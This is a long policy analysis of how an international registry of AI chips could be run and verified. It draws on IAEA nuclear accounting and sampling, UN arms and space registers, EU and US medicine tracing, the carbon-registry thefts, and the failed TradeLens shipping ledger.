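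Perry accepts that any such system depends on accurate data, but argues that the United States and Russia already have strong reasons to keep good records of their warheads. Terrorists could obtain a warhead that a country lost track of, and foreign spies might notice inaccurate declarations. These reasons are weaker for chips. The Malaysian government would not face a disaster if it lost track of 300 of them, and no satellite could see them leave. The cloud company could also keep an accurate list for itself and submit a false one to the ledger.

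Critics made a similar complaint about MATCH, and one described it as "balancing the books for the sake of balancing the books". Vestergaard and colleagues concede that the ledger would not catch deliberate smuggling outside the accounting system, but reply that honest mistakes currently create so many discrepancies that officials can't tell which ones deserve attention. Their argument seems right for chips too, because an unexplained gap of 300 chips would attract much more attention if the rest of the world's records agreed.

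A ledger would also make lies riskier. If the cloud company kept an ordinary database, it could wait until an inspector asked for certain chips and then claim that it had sold the missing ones the week before. On a ledger, it would have had to record the sale when it happened, with the buyer's signature, so it would have committed itself to an account of which chips it held before it knew which ones an inspector would choose. The entries would also determine who was responsible for a diverted chip under the rule in Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, which is that the last recorded holder is responsible. Someone would still have to visit the data centre to check that the chips were there.

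### The work that members cannot hand to software

Members of a distributed registry would still have to decide who could join and how many of them had to approve each entry. Suppose the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands, China and Malaysia ran a ledger together, and any five of them could approve an entry. The first five could approve any entry over China's objection. They could not secretly change past entries, because China would keep its old copy, but no one would have the authority to decide which copy was correct. If all seven had to approve each entry, China could block any record it disliked, and a broken computer in one country could stop the whole ledger. China might also refuse to join if Taiwan had a seat.

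Somebody also has to set a common format, and national laws make this harder. Vestergaard and colleagues expect that developers would have to adapt MATCH to each country's reporting rules. Some national authorities told the researchers they might have to change their laws before they could use outside software, though many thought it would be easier if an international organisation, the OPCW, offered the system.

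Commercial rivals can be just as hard to bring together. IBM and the shipping company Maersk launched a shared ledger for cargo, TradeLens, in 2018. Four years later they announced they were closing it because the rest of the industry had not cooperated enough. Chip companies might be equally wary of a ledger that Nvidia controlled.

People would also have to settle disputes. In Perry's example, a blizzard adds a day to the journey of a Russian train carrying a warhead. The journey then exceeds the treaty's time limit, so Russia cannot produce the usual proof. Russia marks the entry as an exception and explains the delay, and the United States can accept the explanation or send the case to a joint commission. A chip registry would need a similar body to decide what happened to the 300 chips that Taiwan said it had sent and Malaysia said it had not received.

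Supporters can reply that such a body would have much less power than a central operator. It would write the format, admit members and hear disputes, but it could not read the coded records or quietly change them, so a government would gain less by controlling it. Kerry and colleagues point to the internet, where a loose group of organisations sets technical standards with little government involvement. Their example of a lasting body is ICANN, the non-profit that manages domain names. ICANN supports the claim that a light institution can survive, but it is also a single organisation, and its job has to be done consistently because two websites can't share a name, just as two chips can't share an identifier.

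A central operator could adopt some of the same safeguards. If an international agency or a non-profit published the root of its register every day, each government could save it and would notice if the operator later changed an old entry. Detecting such changes would not require a shared ledger, but members would need one to carry on with a complete set of records if the operator closed, lost its funding or shut them out.

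## Can the operator get complete and true records?

An operator that can prove nobody has altered its records still has to get accurate records in the first place. A false entry might list a chip at a site it has already left, which an inspector can discover by visiting the site. A chip that nobody ever registered is much harder to discover, because the inspector has no entry to check.

The IAEA has faced both problems for decades. Its inspectors are better known than its bookkeeping, but the inspections depend on the books.

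### How the IAEA balances the books

A state that puts all its nuclear material under IAEA inspection must first send the agency a full list of it within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It must then report every change, such as an import, a shipment or a loss, within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened. A loss on 1 March therefore need not be reported until 30 April. Plant staff also count everything they hold, typically once a year, and IAEA inspectors come at about the same time to check the count.

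The agency compares what the sender of each shipment reported with what the receiver reported, and it tells governments the results twice a year, according to the IAEA's glossary of inspection terms. It also works out whether each site's figures add up. The U.S. Department of Energy gives the formula in its own glossary:

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

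The part in brackets is the number of chips that should be there according to the records, and the closing stock is the number counted. After the resale and the scrapping, the Malaysian cloud company should have 9,750 of its 10,000 chips. If a count finds 9,450, then (0 + 10,000 − 250) − 9,450 = 300 chips are unaccounted for.

Chips are easier to account for than much nuclear material. Uranium powder and plutonium solutions stick to pipes, and no instrument measures them perfectly, so the IAEA expects a small discrepancy at plants that process them. At a plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel, it expects an uncertainty of about 1%. If the plant handled 1,000 kg, that would be 10 kg, more than the 8 kg the agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. For items that people can count one by one, such as fuel rods or chips, the discrepancy should be zero. The 300-chip discrepancy might be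 a clerical error, but somebody has to investigate it.

A dishonest company could make the answer zero by changing one of the other figures. The IAEA also watches for this, in entries such as waste and losses that a plant could inflate to hide a theft. The cloud company could hide its 300 chips in several ways.

| What the company could claim | Why the books would balance | What could expose the lie |
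|---|---|---|
| Only 9,700 chips arrived | 9,700 − 250 = 9,450 | The designer's report of what it shipped |
| It sold 500 chips, not 200 | 10,000 − 550 = 9,450 | Asking the supposed buyers to confirm |
| It scrapped 350 chips, not 50 | 10,000 − 550 = 9,450 | Demanding proof of destruction |
| All 9,750 chips are still there | The company invents the count | An inspector's own count |

An operator could make the first two checks remotely if both parties to every sale had to report it. It could check the scrapping by requiring an approved recycler to confirm each chip's serial number, although a bribed recycler could confirm chips it never received. Only the last claim requires an inspector to visit the data centre.

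Frequent reports would make inspections more effective. At some nuclear plants, the operator sends the IAEA details of its daily activity through a secure electronic mailbox, and inspectors can arrive at short notice to check them. A cloud company under the same rule would risk being caught each time it filed a false report, because it wouldn't know when inspectors might come.

IAEA inspectors also put seals on containers and install cameras so they don't have to count everything again on the next visit. Seals would suit a chip storeroom but would be a nuisance in a working data centre, where technicians open the racks to replace faulty parts. Cameras and guards at the exits might work better. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, which has a precedent in the START nuclear treaty. It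 estimates that this could be ready in less than two years.

### What a sample of 100 chips can reveal

Of the 9,750 chips on the list, 300 are missing. If an inspector checks 100 random entries, the chance that all of them are true is (9,450/9,750)^100, or about 4%. The inspector therefore has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false entry.

The result depends mainly on the share of chips missing, and hardly at all on the size of the data centre. Checking 100 entries would work about as well at a site with 100,000 chips if 3% of those were missing, so an operator with few inspectors could still check large sites.

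The IAEA does the calculation in reverse. It decides how large a loss it wants to detect, and then works out how many items to check:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here *n* is the number of items to check, *N* is the number on the list, *D* is the smallest number of missing items that would matter, and *β* is the chance of failure that the inspectors will accept. With 9,750 chips on the list and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives these sample sizes:

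| Missing chips the inspector wants to detect | Entries to check |
|---|---|
| 300 | 97 |
| 30 | 927 |
| 16 | 1,665 |
| 3 | 6,159 |

The operator's rules must therefore set the smallest loss of chips that inspections should detect. An export-control official might be satisfied with detecting a loss of 300. Inspectors enforcing the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty would have to check about one chip in six. The IAEA accepts a higher risk of missing a loss than the one used in this table. Even its "high" standard aims for only a 90% chance of detection, and its medium standard aims for 50%.

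These figures are correct only if inspectors recognise every fake. If smugglers have put the missing chips' labels on dummy servers, and the inspector spots only half the dummies, the chance of discovering the loss falls from 95% to about 78%. A better check is to have each chip produce a signed message, which a dummy server couldn't do. This takes longer than reading a label, but it is practical for 100 chips.

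Inspectors who sample entries from the register cannot find a chip that was never registered. If the factory had made 10,200 chips and registered only 10,000, an inspector could check every entry without learning about the other 200. Inspectors can partly fix this by also picking chips in a data centre and looking up their entries. This would expose unregistered chips in buildings they already visit, but a smuggler would presumably keep them somewhere else.

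### What the IAEA can't vouch for

The IAEA's conclusions show how much harder it is to prove that a list is complete than that it is true. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم* reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks at more than 1,400 sites in 2025. For 75 states, it concluded that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use. For another 63 that had accepted its most thorough inspection rules, it could say this only about the material they had declared, because it was still evaluating whether they had any more. For 32 states that had not accepted those rules, it also vouched only for declared material. The IAEA reported that it had reached the stronger conclusion for 75 states the year before as well.

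Iran is an example of what such a list can leave out. The IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places that were part of a secret programme, which ran until the early 2000s. The agency could not determine whether the material was still outside its inspections. Accurate records at Iran's declared sites would not have revealed the undeclared material or activities.

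Nuclear inspectors can look for undeclared work by wiping surfaces with a cloth and sending the dust to a laboratory, which can find tiny traces of uranium or plutonium. Chips leave no such trace, and from a distance they look much like any other computer. Lost or stolen chips would therefore be difficult to find, according to *Mechanisms to Verify*, though searching for secret data centres might work if only those with more than about 50,000 chips mattered. Infrared cameras can detect the heat of undeclared data centres, according to Ansari's survey of hardware controls. But the 300 missing chips would give off no heat in a storeroom, and too little to stand out if they were running in an ordinary office building.

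Exemptions can also leave gaps in the records. Since 1974 the IAEA has offered simpler rules to states with little or no nuclear material. According to the IAEA, the original version suspended both the state's duty to submit a first report and the agency's right to inspect, so the agency could not check whether the state had so little. The agency's board decided in 2005 that this was a weakness and approved a new version, but 11 states still had the old one at the end of 2025. A chip registry that exempted small owners could have the same weakness, because its operator could not tell a company with five chips from one that had secretly collected 5,000 if neither had to report.

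Even good access can end suddenly. After the military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) had received no accounting reports from Iran on any of its declared facilities by 3 September, although inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant in late August. The agency warned that its assurances about Iran's declared material would weaken the longer the stock went unchecked. Losing access would be a worse problem for a chip registry, because chips are easier to move than most nuclear material and have a large legal market.

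### Checks designed for chips

Several checks could reduce the operator's dependence on honest reports, though they are at very different stages of development.

The operator first needs to know that the chip an inspector is examining is the one in the register. Some chips, including the H100, already hold a secret key that could prove this. *Mechanisms to Verify* expresses doubt that these keys are safe from the most capable governments, which could take a chip apart in a laboratory. Anyone who extracted the key could put it in another device, which would then pass for the original.

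One answer is to seal the chip in an enclosure with a small secure processor that destroys the chip, or wipes its key, if somebody opens the enclosure. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit to existing chips. The operator would need physical access to fit the enclosure, so this wouldn't help with chips that the operator couldn't find. Ansari thinks the aim should be to make tampering visible rather than impossible, as the IAEA does with its seals. That seems reasonable for a registry, whose operator mainly needs to know which entries to distrust.

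A key also makes it possible to check a chip's location from afar. A trusted server, say in Kuala Lumpur, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there. In optical fibre, signals travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km.

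A dishonest owner can delay a reply but can't speed it up, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip, or at least its key, is nearby. A slow reply proves very little, because the network may have been busy. The method also can't identify a building, so the cloud company could move 300 chips across Kuala Lumpur without anyone noticing. Chips that were switched off would stop replying, as they might during repairs.

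Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that the method's network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years, including maintenance. That is less than the price of 30 AI chips at $40,000 each. The estimate does not include the inspectors who would have to follow up when chips failed to reply, and they would probably cost far more.

Factory records are the best protection against chips that never enter the register. *Mechanisms to Verify* counts fewer than 20 factories that make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could realistically monitor all of them. But a factory could still under-report its output, because some of the chips it makes don't work and the share varies. For example, a factory that makes 100,000 chips, of which 82,000 work, could report that only 80,000 work and secretly sell the other 2,000.

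An inspector could catch this by checking purchases of parts. If each chip needs five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, the 80,000 registered chips would account for 400,000 stacks. If the memory makers reported selling 410,000, someone would have to explain the other 10,000, which is enough for 2,000 chips. Some of the memory may have been lost when packaging failed, so the gap wouldn't prove cheating. But to hide the extra chips, the factory would need the memory makers, or whoever packaged the chips, to give false figures too.

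Customs records provide another comparison, and Ansari describes research that uses them to identify middlemen and routes around export controls. He rates this kind of analysis as possible today. The customs category for chips covers all kinds of integrated circuits, so the records are more useful for finding a suspicious country or trade route than for finding 300 particular chips.

Site audits need the least new technology but the most cooperation. Ansari rates them as ready now, but says they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. The table compares Ansari's ratings, published in April 2026, with the estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify*, which was published in 2025 but dates from November 2024.

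| Check | 2025 estimate | 2026 rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership and location registry | Less than 1 year | Near-term | Millions of chips are already in use |
| Counting chips at data centres | Less than 1 year | Ready now | Needs access and many inspectors |
| Location by signal timing | 2–4 years | Near-term in software; more research for secure hardware | Stolen keys and silent chips |
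| Hardware that reveals tampering | 1–5 years | More research needed | Must resist a government's laboratory |
| Factory monitoring | Easier than tracing older chips | Ready now in part; near-term if comprehensive | Disputes over defective chips |

The two assessments disagree most about location checks, but they assume different opponents. Software on today's chips may well be good enough to catch an ordinary smuggler, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already estimates which country a chip is in. *Mechanisms to Verify* assesses whether the check could withstand a government willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. An operator that only enforced export controls against smugglers could start soon, while one verifying a US-China treaty would probably have to rely on inspectors for several years.

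Progress on the harder problem looks slow. In March 2026, MIRI's *Summary* of *Mechanisms to Verify* still described secure chips as a good target for research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build controls into their chips, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. The total of five and a half to eight years is about as long as a chip's working life, or longer.

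Chips already in use are a problem for every kind of operator. *Mechanisms to Verify* reports no known central tracking of them, and suggests relying on declarations by their owners, intelligence work and whistleblowers. The designers' sales records would help to find the first buyers. The problem will shrink as old chips wear out, but a treaty limiting AI development could not wait for that.

### Two registers that rely on governments' own reports

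The United Nations has run two registers for decades without inspectors or penalties. Their records suggest how much an operator could learn just by asking governments.

The UN set up its Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait showed how large an arsenal a country could buy without attracting much attention. Each year, the UN invites governments to report how many tanks, combat aircraft, warships and other major weapons they exported and imported, but reporting is voluntary. More than 90 governments reported for 1992, the first year covered, and the number peaked at 126 for 2001. By the late 2010s, fewer than a third of the UN's 193 members reported in a typical year.

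The register still captures more of the arms trade than this suggests. The UN has estimated that it covers more than 90%, because most large exporters have usually reported. Exporters name their customers, so a country's purchases can appear even if its government never reports. When both exporter and importer report, their figures often differ, partly because governments disagree about what counts as a transfer and when it happened.

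Some of the omissions are political. China stopped reporting in 1998 because the United States had included US arms sales to Taiwan, and did not resume until 2007. A chip registry would face this problem on a much larger scale because of Taiwan's share of chip production. Many governments in the Middle East have rarely taken part, and Egypt and others objected that the register left out nuclear weapons. Governments are also under less pressure to report the weapons their own industries make for them. A chip registry with the same gap would leave out Huawei's sales within China.

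The UN register of objects launched into outer space has done better than the arms register. It began as a voluntary list in the early 1960s, and a convention that took effect in 1976 made registration a legal duty for the countries that joined. They must report who launched each object, when and where, and its basic orbit and general function. The convention had about 55 members in 2010 and about 75 by 2024. Most governments still have not joined, but the main space powers have, and the UN's space office estimates that countries have registered nearly nine in ten satellites and other spacecraft. These include spacecraft that countries build and launch for themselves, whereas the arms register is weakest on equipment that countries make for themselves.

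The legal duty is probably only part of the reason, because the convention sets no firm deadline and no penalty for late reports. It also helps that satellites are very hard to hide. A launch is visible from far away, military radars follow objects in orbit, and amateur astronomers track even secret satellites, so a government that left one out would mostly signal that it had something to hide. Countries also have their own reasons to keep lists, because they license their companies' launches and, under a separate treaty, are liable for damage their satellites cause.

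Gaps remain where outsiders can't easily check. When several countries share responsibility for a launch, each sometimes leaves the registration to another. Governments also describe their military satellites vaguely. The Soviet Union listed many of its spy satellites as vehicles for studying the upper atmosphere and outer space. Outsiders could see that the satellites existed, so Soviet officials registered them but concealed their purpose.

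A chip in a data centre is more like an imported tank than a satellite, because outsiders can't see whether the government has reported it. The closest equivalent to a satellite launch is the chip's manufacture. Because few factories make these chips, a voluntary register could be fairly complete for new chips if the main producers took part, just as the arms register is fairly complete for exports, but it would become less reliable with every resale.

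### The powers that each operator would have to borrow

To get complete and true records, somebody has to require reports from owners, enter buildings, punish lies and refuse to sell chips to companies that don't cooperate. None of the proposed operators would have all these powers everywhere.

| Operator | Make owners report | Enter a data centre | Punish a false report | Cut off the supply of chips |
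|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental body | Through its members' laws | By treaty, if the host keeps its promise | Through its members | Only if the supplier states agree |
| Supplier states | By law at home and export licence abroad | By law at home; abroad, as a condition of sale | Fines at home, trade blacklists abroad | Yes, except for chips made in China |
| Industry consortium | By contract with direct customers | By contract with direct customers | Lost deposits or support | Yes, if competition law allows it |
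| Independent non-profit | Through vendors or governments | Through vendors or governments | Lost deposits, if it holds them | Only through vendors or governments |
| Distributed registry | Each member under its own law | Each member on its own territory | Each member on its own territory | Only if supplier states act together |

The supplier states can get the most complete records. They can inspect most of the factories, so they are best placed to find chips that were never registered. In the United States, the Chip Security Act would add a legal basis for checking exported chips. But supplier states must negotiate access to buildings abroad, and a buyer that no longer needs their chips has little reason to let them in.

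An intergovernmental body would be better at finding false entries, because its members would already have agreed to inspections. But it would depend on the supplier states for factory records, and Iran's behaviour in 2025 shows that a host state can stop cooperating. A non-profit could match reports and choose random samples as well as either of them. If the Malaysian cloud company refused to let the non-profit's auditor in, the non-profit would need Malaysia to order access or Nvidia to threaten to withhold the next delivery.

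A distributed registry would leave these powers with its members, so its records would be only as reliable as the least careful member's inspections. Malaysia might check its data centres every month while another country never checked, and their entries would look the same to everyone else. The members could agree to inspect one another, but they would then need many of the rules of a treaty body.

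None of these arrangements can cover the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China unless China agrees. The supplier states could estimate their number from China's imports of machines and memory, but outside estimates of Huawei's production in 2025 differed by about 50%. A better figure would require Chinese factory records and inspectors China was willing to admit.

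## One central database or many linked ones?

If China agreed to report Huawei's chips, its reports could go into a single global database or into a Chinese database that exchanged messages with the others. Both arrangements already exist for other goods. Medicines and emission allowances are useful comparisons because the law requires companies to take part. TradeLens, a shipping ledger that relied on voluntary participation, failed.

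### Medicines in the European Union

Packs of prescription medicine in the EU carry a barcode with a serial number. The manufacturer uploads the number before selling the pack, and a pharmacist scans it before handing the pack to a patient. The pharmacist's national database confirms that the number exists and marks the pack as dispensed. If a criminal has copied the barcode onto a fake, the second of the two packs to be scanned will trigger an alert.

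A central hub links the national databases, under rules in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016). The hub passes each serial number to the countries where the manufacturer plans to sell the pack of medicine. It keeps a description of the product but not the number. If a pharmacist in Finland scans a pack meant for Spain, the Finnish database doesn't hold its number, so it sends the query to the hub. The hub forwards the query to Spain's database and returns the answer.

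This design limits the damage when one part goes down. Suomen Lääkevarmennus, which runs Finland's database, listed planned downtime for the hub in January 2025 and an incident in its own system that February. Finnish pharmacists should still have been able to check packs meant for Finland while the hub was down, and the February incident should not have stopped Spanish pharmacists from checking packs meant for Spain.

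Investigators have more trouble following a pack across a border. National authorities have a legal right to see a pack's full history immediately, but the European Commission's *Trends in the falsification of medicinal products* (2024) found that in practice they could not readily get the foreign part of it. That would be a serious weakness in a chip registry, because smugglers usually take chips abroad. The EU system also does not record where a pack is between the factory and the pharmacy. A chip registry would have to record each owner and location, so it would need more updates per item, and records in two databases would have more chances to conflict.

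The EU passed the law creating the system in June 2011, but pharmacists did not begin scanning until February 2019. Seven months later, about 40% of manufacturers and 25% of pharmacies, wholesalers and other users had still not connected, according to GMP News' *Track & Trace*. Greece connected fully only in 2025, and Queirós's *EMVO and EMVS Update* lists Italy under 2026. Both countries already had national systems and received extra time to replace them. Countries that build national chip registers first could also be slow to join an international one, although Belgium had the same extra time and chose not to use it.

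False alerts were the worst early problem. About 3% of scans produced one, mostly because manufacturers had uploaded wrong data or none, or because pharmacists had not set up their scanners and software properly. At that rate, a legitimate delivery of 10,000 chips would produce about 300 false alerts. That is as many as the chips missing in the Malaysian case, so an investigator could easily have mistaken the real loss for more bad data.

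To keep medicines available, many governments let pharmacists dispense a pack despite an alert if the packaging looked sound. Six countries still allowed this in March 2024. Some pharmacists stopped scanning packs. In September 2023, 26% of packs went to patients without anyone marking them as dispensed.

By December 2025, according to Queirós, the alert rate had fallen to 0.08% and the share of packs that pharmacists marked had risen to about 90%. At that alert rate, a delivery of 10,000 chips would produce eight alerts, few enough for an operator to investigate one by one. But the improvement took almost seven years, longer than most AI chips last.

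Even now, almost all the alerts are mistakes. If the 0.08% rate applies to all 14 billion of the system's yearly transactions, it produces about 11 million alerts a year. The EU's medicines agency confirmed only 11 falsified medicines between 2019 and the European Commission's 2024 report, counting only centrally authorised products. Most fakes are sold on illegal websites that never scan anything. A chip registry would probably have a larger share of real alerts, because smugglers often buy chips from legal sellers. But it would also miss any sale in which both buyer and seller avoided it.

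### Medicines in the United States

The United States chose to have no central database for tracing drugs. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each company that sells a pack must send the buyer an electronic record of the sale. Morris & Dickson's *FDA Provides a Little Breathing Room for Small Dispensers* explains that companies must also answer when a trading partner asks whether a pack is genuine. An official who wants a pack's history has to collect it from the companies that handled the pack, working back from the pharmacy to the manufacturer.

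This protects privacy well, since no hacker can steal the whole country's records from one place. But it is poor at finding unreported losses. If a registry of AI chips worked this way, the designer and the Malaysian cloud company would each keep their own records, and nobody would routinely compare them with a count of the chips. An investigator who suspected a loss would have to ask the cloud company, which has the most reason to hide it.

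The American system has no central database, but it was no quicker to start. Pack-level tracing was due in November 2023, ten years after the law passed, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) delayed enforcement for a year. In June 2024 it gave pharmacies with 25 or fewer full-time pharmacists and technicians until late 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. In August 2026 it gave them another year. Pharmaceutical Commerce (2026) reports that small pharmacies have fewer resources to build or buy systems for exchanging data with manufacturers and wholesalers.

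According to the FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a pharmacy doesn't have to tell the agency that it is using the exemption, so the agency has no list of where the gaps are. The small firm that bought 200 of the Malaysian chips would be in a similar position. A chip registry could exempt such firms from most reporting but still ask them to register their names, so that the operator would know whom to contact.

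| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Manufacturers pay for the databases; pharmacies buy their own scanners | Each company pays for its own systems |
| Who may query | Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies, to check packs; national authorities, mainly to investigate | Trading partners ask each other; officials ask companies |
| From law to first use | Under 8 years | 10 years planned, then further delays |
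| Latest to join | Italy, 2026 | Small pharmacies, November 2027 |
| Error rate | 3% of scans in 2019; 0.08% alert rate in 2025 | No comparable national figure |

The last row probably reflects how the two systems are designed. European operators could measure their false alerts and trace the causes because the queries went through databases they ran. In the American system, no single organisation receives all the queries, so a national error rate would be hard to calculate.

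### A log that checked every transfer

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, limited the emissions of industrialised countries and let them trade the right to emit in units of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. The governments of 38 countries set up national registries that recorded who held the units. All the registries connected to the International Transaction Log, a central computer run by the UN's climate secretariat.

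A registry could not complete a transfer alone. It first sent a proposal to the log, which checked it against the treaty's rules. If the proposal passed, the registry completed the transfer. If it failed, the log sent back a code for the rule the transfer would have broken, and the registry cancelled the transfer, according to UNFCCC's *International Transaction Log*. The log also independently checked how many units each registry held.

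A chip registry could copy this arrangement quite closely. When Taiwan proposed to transfer the 10,000 chips, a central log could check that Taiwan's register still listed them, that nobody had already scrapped them and that Malaysia had accepted them. The log would need the chips' identifiers and the names of the two countries, but not the name of the cloud company or its customers. It could also settle which country was responsible for a chip, which the two governments might otherwise dispute for months.

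Linked registries can still have a single point of failure. UNFCCC's *Registry Systems under the Kyoto Protocol* (2025) warned governments that the central log that approves their registries' transactions would close on 31 March 2026. Unless governments changed their software, most registries would then be unable to complete even cancellations. The closure threatened little harm because trading under the treaty had already ended. A chip registry in daily use would need a backup log or a rule for recording transfers without a log.

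The log could also check transfers only against the rules programmed into it. In 2010 traders discovered that some carbon credits that companies had already used were circulating in the EU market. Hungary's government had resold credits that a Hungarian company had handed in, and a loophole let them back into the market, according to Sartor's *Closing the door to fraud in the EU ETS* (2011). The EU closed the loophole by making registries put used credits into an account from which nobody could sell them. A member state could similarly reopen the entries of scrapped chips and give their numbers to smuggled ones, unless the log rejected any transfer of a closed entry.

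### The thefts from European registries

The EU's emissions trading system used national registries and a central log. Companies held allowances, each allowing one tonne of emissions. By 2011, more than 11,000 industrial sites in 30 countries were taking part, and traders exchanged between 100 million and 500 million allowances a month.

Thieves could steal emissions allowances without breaking into the central log. In January 2010 they posed as a legitimate organisation in emails to companies in Germany, and a handful of companies replied with their login details. With a company's password, a thief could order a transfer that broke none of the log's rules. *European Commission takes action over EU ETS fraud* reports that after one such fraud the Commission said the log's security was intact. That was probably true, but companies had still lost their allowances.

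The thefts grew larger that winter. In November 2010, thieves took 1.6 million carbon allowances, worth at least €15 million, from the Romanian unit of the cement maker Holcim. In January 2011, a firm called Blackstone Global Ventures reported that 475,000 had vanished from its account in the Czech Republic. The firm knew they had gone first to Estonia but could not trace them further, according to Reuters' *EU locks carbon market after security breach*. IEEE Spectrum's *Security Breach Closes European Emissions Trading Systems* cites a Financial Times figure of nearly €30 million for the losses found that month.

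Stolen allowances were hard to find even though every allowance had a serial number. Thieves could resell them in a few clicks, and a buyer on an exchange might not know they were stolen, as an analyst explained in Cedrec's *Brussels hacked off*. The Commission said it had no mandate to publish a list of the stolen numbers. Countries also disagreed about what an allowance legally was, so an honest buyer of a stolen allowance could not be sure of keeping it.

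The weakest registries had put all the others at risk. Since October 2010, EU rules had required each registry to check the identity of new customers and allowed it to suspend suspicious accounts. By 24 January 2011, only half of the 27 EU members had put these rules into effect. Sartor reports that the countries where thieves had succeeded were understood to be among those that had not. The Commission had little power to make governments follow the rules it wrote.

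The European Commission had the power to halt transfers. On 19 January 2011 it suspended nearly all of them in every national emissions registry, including the well-protected ones, then let countries reopen one at a time after it had reviewed their security. Spain was only the seventh to reopen, on 16 February (European Commission, 2011). Lifting the suspension completely took three months, as BusinessGreen's *Investors urge swift security fix for "limping" emissions trading platform* reported. Most trading continued anyway, because about 80% of it was in contracts for later delivery. Chip buyers could not wait so easily. In three months, Google's TPUs alone would add about 800,000 chips to the backlog.

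### Why the EU moved to one registry

The EU replaced the national registries with a single one, run by the Commission, in 2012. It had decided to do this in 2009, before the thefts, but the thefts made the case much stronger. JD Supra's *EU suspends carbon trading* suggested at the time that the thefts might win political support for abolishing the national registries. Sartor expected a single system to make security much simpler for the Commission, which would have one set of software to protect instead of 30 and would no longer have to persuade each government to protect its own.

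Each country still appoints a national administrator to manage its companies' accounts in the shared database, under an EU regulation (EUR-Lex, 2023). A chip registry could divide the work the same way, with Malaysian officials checking the cloud company's identity and an international operator keeping the records.

Under that division, a careless national office can still give an account to a criminal. The European Court of Auditors' *EU Emissions Trading System* (2015) still called the single registry "high-risk" and asked for tighter checks on new accounts. It also noted a marked fall in reported incidents. Centralisation probably helped, but the EU had also introduced a second identity check for users and delays on many transfers, which national registries could have adopted too.

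The largest fraud in the carbon market exploited tax rules and had little to do with databases. Criminals bought allowances abroad without paying value-added tax, resold them at home with the tax added and disappeared with the money. This cost governments more than €5 billion, according to Carbon Pulse, well over a hundred times the value of the allowances stolen in January 2011. Governments fixed this by making buyers, rather than sellers, responsible for paying the tax. A single chip database would likewise do nothing about a national export law that allowed smuggling.

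### A ledger that companies could refuse to join

Maersk and IBM set up TradeLens, a ledger on which shipping lines, ports and customs offices would share one record of each container's journey and so replace a lot of paper. The large shipping lines could hold copies of their own data.

Maersk's rivals were wary of TradeLens because Maersk partly owned it. The head of Hapag-Lloyd, a German competitor, said in 2018 that the system needed to belong to the whole industry. Several rivals joined anyway, and by mid-2019 TradeLens had signed up shipping lines, including Hapag-Lloyd, that carried more than half of the world's container cargo. China's COSCO backed a competing network, GSBN, which began operating in 2021.

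When Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they were closing TradeLens, they said the technology worked. They blamed the industry's lack of cooperation and TradeLens's failure to support itself as a business. The two reasons are closely connected, because a shared record is worth paying for only if most of the ports and customs offices on a route use it, and few of them will pay until most of the others have joined.

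A chip registry would be easier to start in one way, because Nvidia and Google make most of the computing power. It also would not have to sell subscriptions if a law or a deposit scheme funded it. But Nvidia would probably face the same distrust as Maersk, and the Chinese network is a discouraging precedent. China could build its own registry and invite Huawei's foreign customers to join. There would then be two incomplete lists and no agreed way to compare them.

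### Fewer items, higher value and hostile members

The number of chips is not a good reason to divide the database. The European medicines system handles about 14 billion transactions a year, or roughly 440 a second. A chip registry that received 100 million reports a year, far more than Google's TPUs would generate, would have less than 1% of that load.

AI chips are valuable enough to justify slower, more careful checks. An allowance in the Czech theft was worth about €15, while an AI chip costs around $40,000. The EU requires its medicine databases to answer nearly all queries within 300 milliseconds, because a patient is waiting at the counter. A chip buyer could wait a day for confirmation, which would give the real owner time to object to a false sale.

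Stealing a chip's registry entry is also less useful than stealing an allowance. An allowance exists only in a registry, so whoever controls the account has the allowance. If a thief used the Malaysian cloud company's password to record a sale of 300 chips, the chips would still be in their racks. The greater danger is that an insider would record a false sale to account for chips that were already gone. Requiring a signed message from each chip after delivery would expose the false sale.

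The hardest difference to deal with is that some members of a chip registry would be rivals. European governments wanted to stop the theft of carbon allowances and answered to the same courts, yet half of them missed the deadline for basic security. China and the United States would each have a strong reason to break into the other's chip records. Either might also help its own companies hide chips, so a member's bad security might be deliberate.

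### A single point of failure or the weakest member

Suppose, for illustration, that a well-run database has a 2% chance of a serious break-in each year. A single world registry would have a 2% chance of exposing everyone's records. If 30 countries kept equally good databases of equal size, the chance of at least one break-in would be about 45%, but each would expose only a thirtieth of the records, so the average number of records exposed each year would be the same. If half the countries were careless and faced a 10% risk, the chance of at least one break-in would rise to about 85%, and the average number of records exposed would triple.

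These figures probably make both designs look safer than they are. A central database would attract the best-funded spies, and break-ins at linked databases may not be independent. In 2011 thieves attacked several countries' registries within days of each other.

The better choice depends on which kind of failure the members fear most.

| What goes wrong | One central database | National databases with a central log | National databases without one |
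|---|---|---|---|
| Spies break into a database | They could read every country's records | They could read one country's records, or the log's list of which country has each chip | They could read one country's records |
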